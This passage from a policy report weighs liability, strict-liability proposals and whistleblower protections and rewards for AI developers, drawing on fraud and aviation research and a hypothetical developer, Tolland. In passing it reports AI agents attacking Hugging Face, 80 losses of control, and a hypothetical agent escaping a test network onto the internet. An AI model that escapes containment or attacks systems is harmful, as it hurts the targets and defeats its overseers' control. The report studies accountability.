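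Liability after harm has some advantages over duties set in advance. A court can judge precautions that no legislator thought of, and a company cannot escape liability by staying below a computing threshold. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that lobbyists may find many courts harder to influence than one agency. The two approaches also reinforce each other, because courts treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards can gain legal force when a court uses them to decide what care was reasonable.

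Tort law's main weakness is that it depends on a victim who is willing and able to sue. Hugging Face could in principle claim the cost of its clean-up, but its chief executive has publicly accepted that OpenAI meant no harm, so the most serious agent incident so far may never lead to a negligence case. Many claims take years, and most settle before judgment. A company also cannot pay damages larger than its assets, so liability is the weakest deterrent against the largest possible harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort if they had to pick one.

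### Victims' evidence and strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) objects that "victims can't prove what they can't see". For example, the utility whose pumps a criminal wrecked with help from Tolland's model doesn't know that the March test exists, though it would be strong evidence that Tolland foresaw such an attack. The utility may not even know that the criminal used Tolland's model.

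The utility could obtain the test through discovery, so the institute overstates the burden of proof by calling it "impossible". But the utility would first have to identify Tolland, pay lawyers for a long case and defeat Tolland's attempts to have the suit dismissed. If Tolland had never run the test, there would be no result to obtain. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, Tolland would have to send the result to the AI Office by the day of release, before any pumps had stopped.

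The institute's model law of July 2026 would impose strict liability, which means that a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town, but they are reluctant to add new activities to the list, so the institute wants legislatures to do it. The law would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. A model would have to cause at least one of the following, in a single event or over any twelve months:

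- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of $1 billion or more.

Victims and attorneys general could sue, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to their customers. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified copies. A company also could not argue in its defense that the AI had acted on its own. Attorney General Bonta takes the same view of the Hugging Face attack. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as telling reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

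The model law improves on SB 53, which counts each incident separately, by adding up harm over twelve months. The attack on Hugging Face would still fall far below every threshold, so nobody would have had a claim. The wrecked pumps might qualify if a court considered the disruption at one utility significant. The utility would no longer need the March test, but it would still have to prove that Tolland's model caused the damage, and Tolland holds the conversation logs.

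Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. In a November filing that the nonprofits quote, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Liability would bankrupt a company whether the damage was ten times or a thousand times what it could pay, so the largest risks call for rules that apply before the harm occurs.

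### When a risk assessment becomes evidence

Suppose Tolland's tester had written on 4 March: "This model can disable water utilities. Better refusal training would take two months. I recommend that we delay." In a negligence case, this message would show that Tolland knew of the danger and had a feasible remedy when it released the model. Tolland's lawyers might therefore prefer that staff report such findings by phone. They could also ask staff to write vaguely, or to send bad results to the legal department in the hope of keeping them confidential. Attorney-client privilege can protect a request for legal advice, but not the underlying test result.

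Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation lowers a company's liability. They cite Decker and Rauhut's research on nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company governs risk can greatly reduce liability. Their argument is convincing for a company that acts on its findings. If Tolland had delayed the release and retrained the model, the tester's note would be its best evidence of reasonable care.

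A candid assessment is a legal risk mainly for a company that expects to ignore it. Fear of lawsuits therefore probably discourages some frank writing at the companies where frankness matters most, but how much is a guess. Strict liability would weaken the incentive to avoid frank writing, since the company would have to pay for a catastrophe whatever its files contained. A legal duty to test and keep the results would also help, because Tolland would have to have a record, although its staff could still write a bland one.

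The lawsuit gives companies reasons both for and against candour. OpenAI told the attorney general about the 80 losses of control, and the figure became one of the most quoted parts of the lawsuit. Bonta's lawyers can also cite what OpenAI conceded about monitoring in its technical report to show that it had left out an available precaution. But the state also presents OpenAI's sparse answers to its subpoenas as a reason to sue.

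## What other industries show about insider reports and enforcement

Researchers found that employees exposed only about one in six cases of corporate fraud in the United States, but that was more than any other outside check on management. AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured how much insiders add to their enforcement.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 cases of alleged fraud at American companies with at least $750 million in assets, including Enron and WorldCom. The researchers drew the cases from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. They dropped suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, since these might have been frivolous, and narrowed the sample with further checks. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to find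 who had first brought the fraud to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's board or management.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC, the US securities regulator | 7% |
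| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees did so well because they come across fraud in their ordinary work, while an SEC official has to look for it. The 17 percent figure may be too low. The study attributes each exposure to whoever started it, so it attributes Enron's to the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter who never mentioned a source, the case counts as journalism. Nobody knows who would have exposed the frauds that stayed hidden.

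In 2002 Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection had any effect. The result is discouraging for lawmakers who rely on bans on retaliation, but the data end in 2004, which gave employees little time to learn to trust the law. The protection was also weaker than it looked. According to Gitau and colleagues, two senators complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company.

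The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent after a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. But half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent of those whose client's fraud was exposed another way. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation has the same reason to keep quiet.

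Employees withheld their names in 45 percent of the cases they exposed. Of those who gave their names, only about fifteen people on these figures, 82 percent alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of their cases, which they drew at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers. People who reported a problem quietly and kept their jobs rarely appear on such lists, so the rate among all whistleblowers is probably lower.

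### Rewards for fraud and securities tips

The best evidence that money encourages employees to report fraud comes from the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Health care companies earn much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industries. The successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that the rewards did not increase frivolous suits.

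Some of the difference may come from the rules themselves. A nurse who sees a bill for an operation that nobody performed knows the bill is false. An employee in another industry may find it harder to recognise a fraud, whatever the reward for reporting it.

Research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College suggests that rewards can also help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* Lee studied companies subject to American state false claims laws that let private people sue for a share of any money recovered.

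The SEC runs a reward programme that does not rely on private lawsuits. A person who volunteers original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. Awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. For the year to September 2026, the SEC reported 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Smoak's law firm, which represents whistleblowers, still thinks the agency has become less generous. A few very large awards explain much of the variation between years. A single payment of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total.

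Most tips to the SEC earn no money. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips, including some 12,000 from two people, and awards to 48 people. Excluding the tips from those two people, that is roughly one award for every 300 tips, although awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. Even whistleblowers who provide good information may not be paid. One explained complicated transactions to the SEC's staff and identified key witnesses, but had received nothing by the time of the award decision because the SEC had not collected any money.

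These figures show that insiders bring the SEC useful evidence, but they don't show how much enforcement depends on that evidence. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026), and nobody has published how many would have failed without a tip.

### Internal hotlines, and what AI staff think of theirs

Many concerns never reach an authority because employees raise them inside the company. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They found that companies that used their systems more actively faced fewer material lawsuits and paid smaller settlements (quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*). The reduction in lawsuits was modest, at 6.9 percent over three years according to NAVEX (2022), which cites a 2018 version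 of the study.

NAVEX sells hotlines and supplied the data, so it has an interest in this result. The study also can't easily separate the effect of the hotline from the effect of good management, because good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. A safer practical lesson from *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) is that a large number of reports does not necessarily mean that a company has more problems. If Tolland told a regulator that its staff had raised no safety concerns all year, the regulator should ask whether staff knew how to raise them. Stubben and Welch found that fast-growing companies and those with weak internal controls used their reporting systems less, and the leading AI developers are growing fast.

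Evidence from AI companies is thin. The whistleblower support group AIWI interviewed current and former staff of the leading developers, and *Call on AI Companies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about them. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Such consequences, like no longer being invited to meetings, are hard to prove in court. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues, so these interviews cannot show how common such views are. AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University, open to any employee of the leading developers, and plans to publish a report on it.

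The behavior of AI insiders supports the same conclusion. AIWI has documented 22 cases of AI insiders raising concerns, and in 16 of them, nearly three quarters, the insider withheld their name. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one developer sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when it campaigned for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies.

### Aviation's exchange of immunity for information

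On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System is still running. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report errors and near misses. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database.

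In return, the FAA does not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation if it was inadvertent and the pilot filed the report within ten days. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

Reporting to NASA's aviation safety system differs from whistleblowing because pilots usually report their own honest mistakes, while a whistleblower accuses someone else, often an employer who wants to keep the matter quiet. NASA's system is good at finding hazards but nearly useless for punishing a company, because its analysts remove the details an enforcer would need.

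AI developers could use something similar for near misses, which the EU's Code of Practice does not require them to report separately. Suppose an engineer at Tolland misconfigures a test network, and an agent reaches the internet for ten minutes without harming anyone. A confidential report could prompt every other developer to check the same setting that week.

The immunity and anonymity that aviation offers people who report errors would be hard to copy in AI. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it controls their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose and mainly fear their employer. Lawmakers would therefore also have to forbid retaliation, and perhaps offer the company some immunity. Unless that immunity strictly required the error to be inadvertent, Tolland could escape a penalty for a reckless test by reporting it promptly. Anonymity would be difficult because only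 a handful of developers could be the subject of a report that a thousand agents attacked a website, whereas thousands of flights follow similar procedures every day.

### Detection multiplied by the penalty

Economists often describe deterrence with a simple formula:

expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty

Suppose Tolland has a yearly turnover of $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

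| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty if the chance of detection is 5% | Expected penalty if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $30 million | $120 million |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $200,000 |

These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody knows how often authorities detect breaches of AI laws. The calculation leaves out injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) and damage to Tolland's reputation, either of which could cost more than the fine.

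Suppose that Tolland would gain $50 million by skipping a test and releasing its model a month early. Under the EU's maximum fine, skipping the test is worth the risk if the chance of detection is 5 percent, because the expected penalty is only $30 million. At 20 percent, the expected penalty rises to $120 million, which is more than the gain. Under California's $1 million penalty, Tolland would come out $49 million ahead even if it was certain to be caught. California could allege several violations, but it would need more than fifty to make skipping the test a loss.

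If insiders raised the chance of detection from 5 to 20 percent, they would add $90 million to the expected penalty in the EU and $150,000 in California. To deter a large company, the penalty must be substantial and the company must expect to be caught, so protecting whistleblowers does little where the penalty is trivial. "Detection" here includes proof, because a suspicion that an authority cannot support leads to no penalty. Insiders help authorities both detect and prove a breach when they can name the document that proves it.

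The same calculation applies to retaliation, for which California's fine is only $10,000. Gitau and colleagues want the federal whistleblower bill to allow fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, which would be $200 million for Tolland.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI insider may have more to lose than a hospital accountant. The accountant can apply to thousands of other employers, while a specialist in testing the most capable models can apply to perhaps a dozen, where many of the staff know one another. LawAI points out that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, and that California's SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's family. Staff on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Many AI insiders would also lose unvested shares, and Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether a wronged employee can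 recover them.

An insider's report about AI is also harder to judge. Two competent researchers could look at the attack code from Tolland's test of 3 March and disagree about how much the released model would help a real attacker, whereas a forged invoice is false whoever reads it. An authority needs its own experts to decide who is right, and an employee may not know whether the evidence is good enough to report. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower office could include a body to advise people on this before they take the risk of reporting.

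Fraud laws define what a company must not do, whereas AI laws often leave this to the developer's own safety framework. Some breaches are still as clear as a false invoice, such as a missed reporting deadline, a deleted log or a false claim to have run a test. The research on fraud is a fairly good guide to those breaches, but it says little about whether insiders can help an authority prove that a release was too dangerous.

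Speed also matters more with AI. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date that Beri and Baker examined, the typical case lasted about three years. A year-long investigation can still stop wrongdoing of that length, but it would end too late to prevent Tolland's release, which was planned for four weeks after the March test.

One reason insiders may matter more in AI than in fraud is that outsiders have less public information to study. Short sellers and analysts exposed more than a quarter of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample, and much of what they study is public, such as company accounts. Developers' internal tests have no comparable public record. Outsiders can notice an attack on their own systems, as Hugging Face did, but they are unlikely to notice a test that a company skipped.

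### Whether to pay AI whistleblowers

Since AI insiders risk so much, Beri and Baker argue that they should receive a share of the penalty, possibly more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent. To indicate how much staff could be giving up, they cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The health care figures support their case, as does the experimental research they cite, in which rewards made people more likely to report.

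The value of a percentage reward depends on the size of the penalty. At the SEC's rates, a $600 million fine would pay a whistleblower between $60 million and $180 million, while California's $1 million fine would pay at most $300,000. Marcus, the tester in San Francisco, earns $500,000 a year, so that reward would equal about seven months' pay. Under the SEC's rule he would get nothing, because the sanction must exceed $1 million.

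Rewards may attract false or worthless tips. Beri and Baker argue that the number of such tips matters less than how often they lead to a wrongful penalty. They are right about deterrence, but regulators still have to read the tips. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to review tens of thousands of tips a year, and the EU unit that supervises the most capable models has about 36 people for all of its work. The AI industry employs far fewer people than the companies the SEC oversees, so it would produce fewer genuine tips, but two people could still send 12,000. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025.

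Money might also weaken people's moral reasons for speaking up. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether payment undermines such motives. In health care, any such loss seems to have been smaller than the gain from paying whistleblowers.

The timing of rewards is a more serious problem for safety. When the reward is a share of the penalty, an employee who persuades managers to run a missing test before release gets nothing, and one who wants a larger payment has a reason to wait while the breach gets worse. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably. It can also pay more to whistleblowers who first reported internally. An AI programme would need both rules, and should probably treat delay more harshly, because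 a late report about a dangerous model might lead to deaths, whereas courts can sometimes recover the money investors lose when fraud is reported late.

A reward could also tempt staff to copy more than they need. A developer's model weights or attack code could be much more valuable to a foreign spy than a hospital's invoices. The programme could refuse to pay anyone who took such files, and pay in full for a report that only names the missing test and its date.

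On balance, the evidence supports paying whistleblowers who report clear breaches where fines are large, as they can be in the EU, which currently pays them nothing. Where penalties are as small as California's, a fund that replaced lost salary and shares would help someone like Marcus more than a percentage of the penalty. Paying for warnings about dangers that break no rule is much harder to justify, because there would be no penalty to share and an official would have to decide how much a forecast was worth.
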